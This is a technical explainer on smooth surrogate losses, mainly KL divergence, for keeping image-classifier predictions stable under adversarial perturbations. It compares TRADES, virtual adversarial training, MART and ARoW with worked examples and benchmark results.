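# Differentiable surrogates for prediction consistency in robust training

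## The discrete objective and why it cannot be trained directly

Robust training is a family of methods for building classifiers whose output stays the same when someone slightly changes the input. The problem of unstable outputs became prominent with image classifiers. A neural network that labels photographs correctly will often mislabel them after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) gives an example in which accuracy falls from about 96% on ordinary images to almost zero on altered ones.

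The goal is for the model to give a picture and its perturbed version the same label. Whether two labels match is a yes-or-no condition, but neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the model's weights change. Practitioners therefore train the model to reduce a smooth measure of the difference between its two outputs, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and expect the labels to match as a result. How far that expectation holds is disputed.

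### From logits to a yes-or-no answer

A classifier with K classes computes K real-valued scores for each input, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which are all positive and sum to 1. The model's prediction, F(x), is the argmax, the class with the largest entry. Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the argmax is the same for the logits and the probabilities.

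The perturbation set S(x) contains x and every altered version of x for which the model's prediction should stay the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) first fixed this set, then trained the model to have a low loss on the member with the highest loss. They mostly used the set of images in which no pixel value differs from its value in x by more than a fixed amount ε. Given a clean input x and a perturbed input x′ from S(x), the disagreement indicator is 1 if F(x) ≠ F(x′) and 0 otherwise.

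A small example shows the problem. The input is a single number x, and the logits are w·x for "cat", x + 1.8 for "dog" and a constant 0.5 for "fox", with the weight w at 3. The clean input is x = 1 and the perturbed input is x′ = 0.8.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Softmax output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 1.0 | 3.0, 2.8, 0.5 | 0.526, 0.431, 0.043 | cat |
| Perturbed, 0.8 | 2.4, 2.6, 0.5 | 0.422, 0.515, 0.063 | dog |

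At w = 3, the indicator is 1. Raising w to 3.01 changes the two cat logits to 3.01 and 2.408, but the predictions are still cat and dog, so the indicator is still 1. On the perturbed input, cat overtakes dog only when w reaches 3.25. On the clean input, cat falls behind dog only when w drops to 2.8. The indicator is therefore 0 when w is below 2.8, 1 between 2.8 and 3.25, and 0 above that. Its derivative is zero on all three stretches and does not exist at the two jumps, so gradient descent starting at w = 3 would stay there. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) makes the same point about step functions in general, that the derivative is well defined away from the jump but carries no information.

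The indicator is 0 below 2.8 because the model labels both inputs "dog" there. If the animal is a cat, the predictions agree but are both wrong.

Minimising the error count would be hard even for a method that needed no gradients. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, recall a result about half-spaces, the simple classifiers that split the inputs with one flat boundary. When no half-space fits the data perfectly, finding one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it in reasonable time on every dataset, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) gives a stronger result. Even if some half-space errs on only a tiny fraction ε of the data, it is NP-hard to find one that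 errs on at most 1/2 − ε, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, add that the robust version of the problem is hard even when the size of the perturbation is zero. These are worst-case results, and real datasets may well be easier, but if most computer scientists are right, they rule out an efficient general-purpose method for minimising the error count itself.

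### Splitting robust error in two

Write y for the true class of x. Three error rates recur throughout this literature:

- Clean error is the share of inputs with F(x) ≠ y. Some papers call it natural error.
- Robust error is the share of inputs for which some x′ in S(x) has F(x′) ≠ y.
- Boundary error is the share of inputs with F(x) = y for which some x′ in S(x) has F(x′) ≠ y.

Robust error equals clean error plus boundary error. If F(x) ≠ y, the input counts towards robust error (take x′ = x) and clean error, but not boundary error. If F(x) = y, it does not count towards clean error, and it counts towards robust error exactly when it counts towards boundary error.

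The second line also shows why agreement between predictions matters. When F(x) = y, the condition F(x′) ≠ y is the same as F(x′) ≠ F(x), which doesn't involve the label. Yang and colleagues write boundary error in this form, as disagreement on inputs that the model gets right. To lower robust error, an engineer can therefore work separately on getting clean inputs right and on keeping the prediction fixed across S(x), and the latter needs no labels.

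A classifier can have low clean error and high boundary error, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues construct a case with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and labels that alternate in stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has zero clean error, but every input lies within ε of a stripe of the other class, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always predicts "positive", whatever the input, has clean error 1/2 and boundary error 0, which gives it a lower robust error of 1/2.

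*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found three answers in use for what a perturbed prediction should match: the model's own clean prediction, the true label of the clean input, or the true label of the perturbed input. The disagreement indicator uses the first, and robust error, as defined above, uses the second. The third is arguably the most useful to know, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that it is usually impossible to measure because nobody has labels for the perturbed points. All three coincide if the model is right on clean inputs and no allowed perturbation changes the true label. The second condition seems safe for imperceptible pixel changes but can fail for other perturbations.

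### Smooth replacements

A surrogate loss is a differentiable function minimised in place of a discrete error. The standard surrogate for clean error is cross-entropy, −log p_y, which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability. For the clean input above, with "cat" as the true class, it is −ln 0.526 ≈ 0.64. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that a surrogate should also be an upper bound on the error, so that pushing it down forces the error down too. Cross-entropy meets this condition with base-2 logarithms, because the model never gives the true class of a misclassified input a probability above 1/2.

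For the agreement part, practitioners add a consistency term, a penalty on different outputs for clean and perturbed versions of the same input. With p as the clean output and q as the perturbed one, KL(p||q) = Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. In the example:

0.526 ln(0.526/0.422) + 0.431 ln(0.431/0.515) + 0.043 ln(0.043/0.063) ≈ 0.023

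Unlike the indicator, the KL divergence changes when w changes slightly. Raising w from 3 to 3.01 moves it from 0.0228 to 0.0230, so its derivative is about +0.021. Gradient descent on KL alone would therefore lower w, towards the range where the model labels both inputs "dog". This is why the consistency term is combined with cross-entropy on the clean input, whose derivative here is about −0.47. Even with the KL term multiplied by 6, the weight that *SORA* (2026) uses for TRADES (the best-known method of this type), the total derivative is still about −0.35. Gradient descent on the combined loss therefore raises w, and once w passes 3.25 both predictions are "cat".

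However, KL is not an upper bound on the disagreement indicator. In the example, the indicator is 1 and KL is 0.023. Multiplying KL by a fixed constant does not make it an upper bound, because two outputs with different top classes can be arbitrarily close together.

### Searching for the worst perturbation, and testing the result

The consistency term compares predictions at the original input and a perturbed one, but a random perturbation will often fail to reveal an inconsistency. Training therefore runs an inner search for the worst input in S(x) before each weight update. The indicator cannot guide this search either, because starting from x = 1, it stays at 0 until the input falls below 0.9.

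Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead searches using a smooth loss. It starts at a random point in S(x), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves each pixel a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside S(x), PGD projects it back to the nearest point in S(x). It repeats these steps, often about ten times in training. With KL as the loss, the random start is essential because the divergence is at its minimum at x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero.

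Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. The clustering is decent evidence about how high the cross-entropy can go, but weaker evidence about whether the search finds the inputs where the class changes.

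Evaluation calls for something tougher than the search used in training. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed PGD's failures partly on its fixed step size and partly on cross-entropy, and assembled AutoAttack to get around both. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that sets its own step size, run on cross-entropy;
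- the same search run on a ratio of logit differences, which does not change when a model scales all its logits up or down;
- FAB, an existing gradient-based attack of a different design;
- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. It is still the usual test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores by AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack is a collection of attacks and not a proof, a model that withstands it may still fail against another attack, and Croce and Hein themselves offer it only as a minimal test.

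### Two meanings of "consistency"

"Consistency" has two unrelated meanings here, which are often confused. Prediction consistency means that the model gives the same class, or similar outputs, on x and x′. *SORA* uses the word this way in describing the KL term as encouraging "prediction consistency under perturbations". Statistical consistency is a property of a surrogate loss, and it means that driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the target error to its minimum. Calibration is the version of this property that is checked input by input, and H-consistency is the version for a restricted class of models H. Ordinary cross-entropy, for example, is statistically consistent for clean error, but it produces models whose predictions flip under tiny perturbations.

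Statistical consistency also depends on the model being flexible enough, and training on a surrogate can fail badly when it isn't. An example adapted from Ben-David and colleagues has 100 points on a line: 49 positives at +0.01, 49 negatives at −0.01, one positive at −1 and one negative at +1. A threshold at zero classifies 98 of them correctly. But the linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, gets those 98 wrong, because the two distant points affect the loss so strongly that minimising it reverses the predictions for all the others.

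### Why a divergence

Another way to get a gradient out of an argmax is to divide the logits by a small number, the temperature, until the softmax output is almost all-or-nothing. But the gradients then vanish too. In the example, the derivative of the clean "cat" probability with respect to w falls from 0.25 at temperature 1 to about 0.0000002 at temperature 0.01. Croce and Hein saw this in a published defence whose logits were so large that almost every gradient coordinate vanished and PGD stopped working. The straight-through gradient instead uses the hard argmax in the forward computation and the derivative of a smoother function in the backward one. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) calls it "clearly a biased estimator", with no guarantee of even the right sign through several layers, although *Exact Discrete Stochastic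 Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that it optimises well in practice on simulation problems. A divergence is convenient to train on because it has an exact gradient and registers a drift in the probabilities before the class flips, but this doesn't establish that its minimum is the right solution.

Researchers hold roughly three views on using KL divergence as a surrogate for prediction disagreement. Some think it is a justified substitute, some think it works only after reweighting or reshaping, and others think the surrogate should be chosen by what minimising it provably guarantees. The dispute depends on four questions: when a small divergence implies the same class, whether searching on a smooth loss finds the perturbations that change the prediction, whether outputs should be similar under perturbation at all, and whether token-by-token agreement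 (a token is a word or part of a word) ensures that a language model gives the same answer.

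## The case for KL as a stand-in for changed predictions

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed penalising KL under worst-case perturbation to make models generalise better, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) developed the penalty further. Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019, along with the first published theorem to justify it. The case for KL as a substitute for changed predictions rests mainly on that theorem and on how well the method has worked since.

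### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues believed that most natural systems respond smoothly to their inputs, so a model should give similar outputs on nearby inputs. Training with random noise encourages this, but earlier work had found that such models often stay very sensitive to changes in one particular direction. The original form of adversarial training needs labels because it looks for the change that most lowers the probability of the true class. Virtual adversarial training replaces the label with the model's own clean output p and looks for the small change that maximizes KL(p||q), where q is the output on the changed input. The full training loss is cross-entropy on the labelled examples plus the average worst-case divergence over all examples, labelled or not. The weight update treats p as a fixed target (a stop-gradient), so gradients flow only through q.

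The gradient of KL is zero at the clean input, so it gives no direction for the search. For a small change r, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives, so the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Computing that eigenvector exactly would take far too long for an image. The method picks a random direction, moves a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient of KL there, and rescales that gradient to the full allowed length. Repeating these steps would bring the result closer to the true eigenvector, but one round was enough for good results on the benchmarks tested.

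Searching for the worst direction gave a much lower test error than applying the same penalty to random perturbations. With labels for only 100 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the error was 1.36% with the search and 6.81% with random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the errors with 4,000 labels were 14.87% and 18.56%, respectively. These are error rates on unperturbed images, so they don't measure robustness to attack.

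Miyato and colleagues also ran a toy problem with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in the plane, which shows why the penalty might help with changed predictions. Early in training, the decision boundary ran through clusters of points, and the divergence was high there. Lowering the divergence pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters. Robust training also aims to move the boundary away from the inputs, because a prediction can only change if the boundary is close enough to the input for an allowed perturbation to cross it.

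### A bound for two classes

Zhang and colleagues developed their theory for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The model computes a single score f(x) and predicts its sign. If perturbing x to x′ flips the prediction, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs and their product is negative. Any non-increasing, non-negative function φ with φ(0) ≥ 1 is at least 1 when the product is negative and at least 0 otherwise, so φ(f(x)f(x′)) is an upper bound on the disagreement indicator. Dividing the product by a positive constant λ doesn't change its sign, so φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is also an upper bound.

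Two familiar choices of φ are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − a), and the logistic loss, log₂(1 + e^(−a)). If f(x) = 2 and f(x′) = −0.5, the product f(x)f(x′) is −1, and the two losses are 2 and 1.89. If f(x′) = +0.5, the product is 1, and the losses fall to 0 and 0.45.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on robust error by splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error. Boundary error is the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean but whose prediction changes somewhere in S(x). Dropping the requirement that the clean prediction be correct can only raise this fraction. The average over inputs of the largest φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) bounds the larger fraction from above, so it also bounds boundary error.

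The clean part uses a 2006 result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe to convert surrogate loss into error. Suppose the label of some input is +1 with probability (1 + θ)/2, so that θ = 0 is a coin toss and θ = 1 is certainty. The best score with the wrong sign gives a higher expected loss than the best score overall. The ψ-transform, ψ(θ), is the largest convex function that never exceeds this extra loss. If the extra loss is positive for every θ above zero, the surrogate loss is calibrated. The 2006 result is that ψ(excess clean error) is at most the excess surrogate risk, where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any classifier could reach.

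Theorem 3.1 puts the two parts together. Write R_rob for robust error, R_φ for the surrogate risk E φ(f(x)y), and a star for the lowest achievable value, so that R*_nat is the lowest achievable clean error. Then

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ),

where the maximum is over x′ in S(x). The bound holds for every data distribution, every (measurable) score function f and every positive λ. It concerns averages over the whole distribution, and the authors left its extension to finite training sets for later work.

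The strongest part of the case is that a smooth quantity involving no labels limits how often predictions change, and a second smooth quantity limits the error on clean inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that Mądry's objective, which trains on the loss of the worst perturbed input, is also an upper bound on robust error. They object that this bound may be loose in complex problems and that the objective doesn't let the engineer control the two kinds of error separately.

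### What "tight" means

The abstract of the TRADES paper describes the bound as the tightest possible "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". This is based on Theorem 3.2, which states that for any target value between 0 and 1, there is some distribution, some f and some λ for which the excess robust error equals that value and the bound exceeds it by an arbitrarily small amount. So no smaller function could replace ψ⁻¹ and still be valid for every distribution. But the bound may still not be close to the true error for an image classifier.

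The proof uses a distribution on two points and a model whose score is negative everywhere. For example, suppose the label is always +1, the score is −0.01 on every input, the loss is the hinge loss and λ = 0.0001. The model is wrong on every input, so its excess robust error is 1. Its surrogate risk is 1.01, and ψ⁻¹ is the identity for the hinge loss, so this term stays at 1.01. The product f(x)f(x′) is 0.0001, and dividing it by λ gives 1, where the hinge loss is zero. The bound is therefore 1.01, while the excess robust error is 1.

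No perturbation changes a prediction in this example, so all the error is clean error. The consistency term also vanishes. Theorem 3.2 therefore shows only how tight the clean-error term of the bound is in the worst case. The case for KL as a stand-in depends on how closely the consistency term follows the rate of changed predictions, which the theorem doesn't establish.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the bound on MNIST images. They trained a small convolutional network to tell 1s from 3s, using the hinge loss and a perturbation radius of 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), and estimated both sides of the inequality on the test set. For four values of λ from 2 to 5, the two sides differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068, which they describe as very small. However, the left side was itself only about 0.006, because robust accuracy was about 99.4% and they estimated the lowest achievable error as zero.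 The bound was therefore roughly twice the true value. That is still respectable for a bound that covers every distribution, but the task was very easy, and the test used the two-class loss from the theorem rather than the loss people use to train large models.

### From the theorem to the training loss

The commonly used loss differs from the theorem in four ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the differences they introduced and call the multi-class version a heuristic.

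They dropped ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relied on λ to compensate approximately. This changes nothing for the hinge loss. For the logistic loss, ψ⁻¹ is very steep near zero, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 guarantees only that excess clean error is below about 0.17. A single constant can't reproduce that curve, so training no longer minimises the bound.

λ also moved from inside the loss to outside, where 1/λ multiplies the whole consistency term. This is a bigger change than it looks. Take the logistic loss with products of +1 (same prediction) and −1 (changed prediction), and set λ to 0.1. Inside the loss, λ makes the penalties 0.00007 and 14.4, which is close to a yes-or-no test. Outside, the penalties are 4.5 and 18.9, so the model still pays heavily for pairs that agree. In the theorem, λ controls how sharply the term separates agreement from disagreement. In the training loss, it sets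 the price of the term relative to clean accuracy. Most later papers write β for 1/λ.

With more than two classes, there is no single score whose sign can flip, so there is no product to put into φ. Zhang and colleagues replaced φ with a multi-class calibrated loss between the two output vectors, giving cross-entropy as an example. But calibration concerns a model's output and a label, and the theorem does not cover a calibrated loss between two outputs that both change during training.

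The last change, from cross-entropy to KL, belongs to common usage, and Yang and colleagues and *SORA* both write TRADES this way:

−log p_y + β · max KL(p||q).

The cross-entropy between the clean output p and the perturbed output q, −Σ p_k log q_k, equals KL(p||q) plus the entropy of p, a measure of how spread out p is. Because p is fixed during the inner search, cross-entropy and KL lead to the same perturbation. They differ in the weight update, where cross-entropy also pushes the model towards more confident clean outputs. The TRADES paper allows either output to take the label's place, but its remark that the clean input is a minimum of the search objective is correct for cross-entropy only when the clean output is the target, as it is in KL(p||q).

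KL divergence measures how much the model's output changes between x and x′, while the theorem's term measures distance from the decision boundary. Suppose that a two-class model gives both inputs a score of 0.1. With λ = 1, the theorem's term is 0.99 because both inputs are very close to the boundary, but the KL divergence is zero because the outputs are identical. Because KL doesn't account for distance from the boundary, a small KL doesn't by itself rule out a changed prediction (a later section gives the proof). The method keeps the theorem's general design: a loss for clean accuracy, a smooth penalty on the worst change in output, and a weight that balances them. I think the paper fairly describes the method as "inspired by our theoretical analysis".

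### The training procedure

Algorithm 1 of the TRADES paper repeats these steps until training converges:

1. Read a batch of labelled images (128 at a time for CIFAR-10).
2. For each image x, set x′ to x plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.
3. Run K steps of PGD from x′ to raise the loss between the two outputs.
4. Update the weights to lower the sum of the clean cross-entropy and β times the loss between the outputs on x and x′.

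For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set K to 10, the step size to 0.007 and the radius to 0.031, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

The random noise in step 2 moves the search off the clean input, where the gradient is zero. The noise is tiny compared with the radius, and the gradient just after it is also tiny, but the first move is full-sized because step 3 uses only the gradient's sign. Torchattacks, a library of attacks, implements the search with the same noise and ten steps by default. It holds the clean logits fixed, which doesn't affect the search because x doesn't change.

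### Both outputs move

The weight update is where TRADES parts from virtual adversarial training, since the gradient flows through both outputs. For the k-th logit on the perturbed input, the derivative of KL(p||q) is

q_k − p_k,

and for the k-th logit on the clean input it is

p_k (log(p_k/q_k) − KL(p||q)).

In the cat, dog and fox example from the previous section, the derivatives for the perturbed logits are −0.104, +0.084 and +0.020, so gradient descent raises "cat" on the perturbed input and lowers the other two. The derivatives for the clean logits are +0.104, −0.087 and −0.017, which are almost equal in size to those for the perturbed logits and opposite in sign. Gradient descent therefore lowers "cat" on the clean input and raises "dog" and "fox", so the two outputs move towards each other.

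This explains why KL alone would lower the weight w in that example, leading the model to label both inputs "dog". The weight multiplies the input, which is 1 for the clean version and 0.8 for the perturbed one, so the clean output's contribution to the gradient (+0.104) slightly outweighs the perturbed output's (−0.083). If the clean output were a fixed target, as in virtual adversarial training, only the −0.083 would remain, and gradient descent would raise w towards the range where both predictions are "cat". TRADES relies on the clean cross-entropy to keep the clean output in place.

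### Training without labels

The consistency term contains no label, so it can use unlabelled images. Virtual adversarial training did this from the start, and Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES extends to unlabelled data in the same way, because more images give a better estimate of the average in the second term.

They cite several papers exploring the idea at the time, two of which are now on RobustBench. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10 and *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* has 56.03%, against 53.08% for the original TRADES model. Both used a somewhat smaller network than TRADES. The comparison isn't controlled, but it fits the claim that extra images help.

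### The original results

Zhang and colleagues varied β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD:

| β = 1/λ | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.2 | 37.7% | 89.6% |
| 1 | 44.7% | 87.0% |
| 3 | 49.7% | 83.8% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 81.7% |

The term clearly has an effect, since robust accuracy nearly doubles over the range of β. But the trade-off worsens as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point and lowers clean accuracy by about 2. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the whole range, probably because the task is easier, as the authors suggest.

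The main comparison in the TRADES paper used a larger network, WideResNet-34-10. With β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.92% clean accuracy, compared with 47.04% robust and 87.30% clean for Mądry's method. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered TRADES's robust accuracy only to 56.43%. An older method that penalises changes in output under random noise, retrained for the comparison, had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. So a consistency term gives almost no protection against an attacker if nothing searches for the worst perturbation. A TRADES model also won the defence track of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, out of about 2,000 submissions. Attackers there needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

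TRADES's lead over Mądry's method has not held up as well. AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of both original models by about 3 points, so the gap on RobustBench is still 9 points, 53.08% to 44.04%. But when Yang and colleagues retrained both methods on the same architecture, TRADES had 54.31% under AutoAttack and Mądry's method had 53.98%. Mądry's method was slightly ahead under 20-step PGD. On the harder CIFAR-100, TRADES led by 0.4 points under AutoAttack. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from other details of training, not from the choice to penalise the difference between outputs instead of training directly on perturbed images.

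### TRADES on current leaderboards

The original TRADES model now ranks 67th of the 99 entries in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table, but the top entry was trained with the TRADES loss, at β = 5. That model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The second entry is a modified copy of it, and the third is a smaller model from the same paper. The newest entries in the table date from 2024, though *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench in July 2026 as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind.

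The loss alone doesn't explain the 20 points between first place and 67th, because the winning recipe also includes a much larger network, 300 million synthetic images, label smoothing and an average of the weights over the course of training. Other entries allow a rough comparison of loss and scale. Cui and colleagues' *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, which uses a reshaped KL term, is ninth with 67.73%. The tenth entry has the same architecture and number of synthetic images, and scores 67.31%. The fifth entry, from the same paper as the tenth, uses a larger network and two and a half times as many synthetic images, and scores 70.69%. In these comparisons, increasing the scale added about eight times as many points as changing the loss.

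On CIFAR-100, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%, and Cui's loss is fourth with 39.18%.

Recent studies still use TRADES as a standard method, but with different values of β. *SORA* follows the original recommendation of 6. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares TRADES with classic adversarial training and fixes β at 1, on the grounds that the classic method has no such setting and tuning β would give TRADES an unfair advantage. That is reasonable for a comparison, but robust accuracy differed by 6 points between β = 1 and β = 5 in the ResNet-18 sweep, so fixing β at 1 may well understate what TRADES can do. The theorem doesn't help in choosing β, because it holds for every positive λ and its λ appears in a different place in the formula.

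## The case for reweighting or reshaping the KL term

TRADES gives the KL term the same weight β on every input, including inputs that the model misclassifies. Several groups keep its overall design but vary the weight by input, because they think a uniform weight is a mistake. Others keep the uniform weight and change how the KL term moves the two outputs.

### Agreement on a wrong prediction

Suppose the animal in the cat, dog and fox example is a dog. The model labels the clean input "cat" and the perturbed input "dog", so the perturbation has corrected a mistake. KL still penalises the pair exactly as before, and its gradient pushes the perturbed output towards "cat". If the model had given both inputs the same wrong output, KL would be zero.

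When a model misclassifies a clean input, making its perturbed predictions agree with the clean one can't lower robust error, because the input already counts towards that error. TRADES relies on the clean cross-entropy to correct such mistakes, while its consistency term pulls the perturbed outputs towards them. One of the best-known alternatives to TRADES strengthens the consistency term on misclassified inputs, although the obvious remedy would be to weaken it there.

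### MART

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, began with an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained an 8-layer network with Mądry's method, which reached 87% accuracy on the training images. They set aside the 13% that it got wrong and an equally large group that it got right. Then they retrained the network several times, each time treating one of the two groups differently:

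- Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during training lowered robust accuracy drastically. Doing the same to the correctly classified group lowered it only slightly.
- Replacing PGD with a weak one-step attack made almost no difference on the misclassified group, but lowered robust accuracy on the other.
- Adding a KL term to the loss helped in both groups, and helped more on the misclassified one.

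The last result led to MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training). Written with yes-or-no conditions, its objective for one input is

1[F(x′) ≠ y] + 1[F(x) ≠ F(x′)] · 1[F(x) ≠ y],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and x′ is the worst perturbation. If the clean prediction is right, F(x) ≠ F(x′) and F(x′) ≠ y are the same condition, so a disagreement penalty would only repeat the first term. If the clean prediction is wrong, Wang and colleagues argue, getting the perturbed input right may be too hard, and a stable output is a more reachable goal.

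Taken literally, this objective penalizes consistent mistakes less than inconsistent ones. If x shows a dog and the model labels it "cat", the loss is 1 when the model also labels x′ "cat" and 2 when it labels x′ "fox", although the robust error is the same in both cases.

The loss that MART actually minimises is

BCE(q, y) + λ · KL(p||q) · (1 − p_y).

The factor 1 − p_y replaces the condition that the clean prediction is wrong, and λ sets the strength of the term. BCE here means "boosted cross-entropy", −log q_y − log(1 − max q_k), where the maximum is over the wrong classes. Its second part grows as the probability of the most likely wrong class increases.

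MART also compares the label with the perturbed output, while TRADES compares it with the clean output. The KL term in MART then draws the clean output towards the perturbed one. Lowering the loss also raises p_y directly, because the weight on the KL term falls as p_y rises. These changes discourage the two outputs from agreeing on the wrong class, even though the KL term is weighted most heavily on misclassified inputs.

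The ablations suggest that applying the boosted loss to adversarial rather than clean inputs matters a good deal. When Wang and colleagues moved it to clean inputs, a ResNet-18 overfitted severely late in training. Removing the weight 1 − p_y or the KL term also lowered robust accuracy significantly. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly limited overfitting after epoch 80.

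On the larger WideResNet-34-10, MART reached 58.56% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.40% for TRADES. Wang and colleagues also attacked a MART model with SPSA, a method that needs no gradients, and got no lower accuracy than with PGD. They took this to confirm that gradient masking didn't explain the improvement. TRADES later scored higher than MART under AutoAttack.

### A multi-class bound with a condition on the true class

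Yang and colleagues objected that MART had no theoretical explanation, and derived their own weight from a bound on robust error. Their method is called ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization). Let z be a point in S(x) where the prediction differs from F(x), if S(x) contains one, and any point in S(x) otherwise. Write q for the output at z. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

R_rob ≤ E 1[F(x) ≠ y] + E 1[F(x) ≠ F(z)] · 1[q_y < 1/2].

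The first term is clean error. The second covers boundary error, which occurs when the model classifies a clean input correctly but misclassifies it under some perturbation. For such an input, the prediction at z differs from the correct clean prediction, so the true class is not the top class at z and its probability there is below 1/2 (ignoring exact ties). The input therefore meets both conditions and counts toward the second term.

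The bound covers any number of classes, unlike the theorem behind TRADES. With two classes, it equals robust error because a wrong prediction can only change to the right one, where q_y is above 1/2. With three or more classes, it can overcount because a change from one wrong class to another adds to both terms.

The condition on q_y partly solves the problem of agreement on wrong predictions. If the animal in the example is a dog, q_y is 0.515 and the second term is zero, so the bound does not penalize this disagreement.

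None of these conditions gives a usable gradient, so ARoW makes four replacements:

1. **The search.** PGD, run on KL or cross-entropy, supplies a point x′ in place of z. This is only a proxy, because PGD may miss a changed prediction, and the estimate is then too low.
2. **Clean error.** Label-smoothed cross-entropy replaces the first indicator. It moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others. At the CIFAR-10 setting, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the other nine. A short calculation shows that the loss is then at least 1.35 on every misclassified input, so it is an upper bound.
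3. **Disagreement.** The term λ · KL(p||q) replaces 1[F(x) ≠ F(z)]. This is a proxy too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that KL is not an upper bound on the yes-or-no loss, and explain that they used it to keep the objective similar to TRADES.
4. **The true-class condition.** The expression 2(1 − q_y) replaces 1[q_y < 1/2]. It is an upper bound, since it is above 1 whenever q_y is below 1/2 and never negative.

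The result is label-smoothed cross-entropy on the clean input plus 2λ · KL(p||q) · (1 − q_y). Two of the four replacements are upper bounds, but the complete loss isn't, because KL does not upper-bound the disagreement term it replaces. Yang and colleagues say it would be worth finding a different surrogate for that term.

### The penalties compared

In the cat, dog and fox example, the KL is 0.0228 whichever animal is in the picture, but the weights in MART and ARoW depend on the true class, so the three penalties differ. The table leaves out the multipliers β and λ.

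| True class | Clean prediction (cat) | Perturbed prediction (dog) | Plain KL | MART | ARoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | wrong | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.026 |
| Dog | wrong | right | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.022 |
| Fox | wrong | wrong | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.043 |

Only the first row is a boundary error, and MART gives it the smallest of its three penalties. ARoW's theorem assigns 0 to the "dog" row and 1 to the "cat" row, but ARoW's penalty for the "dog" row is only slightly smaller. The factor 2(1 − q_y) passes smoothly through 1 at q_y = 1/2, so cases near that point get almost the same weight.

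The methods differ more on confident predictions. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean input and 0.2 on the perturbed one. KL is 1.15, MART's penalty is 0.11 and ARoW's is 1.83. MART still penalizes this input mainly through its boosted cross-entropy on the perturbed output, which is 3.2, and very little of its loss comes from the consistency term.

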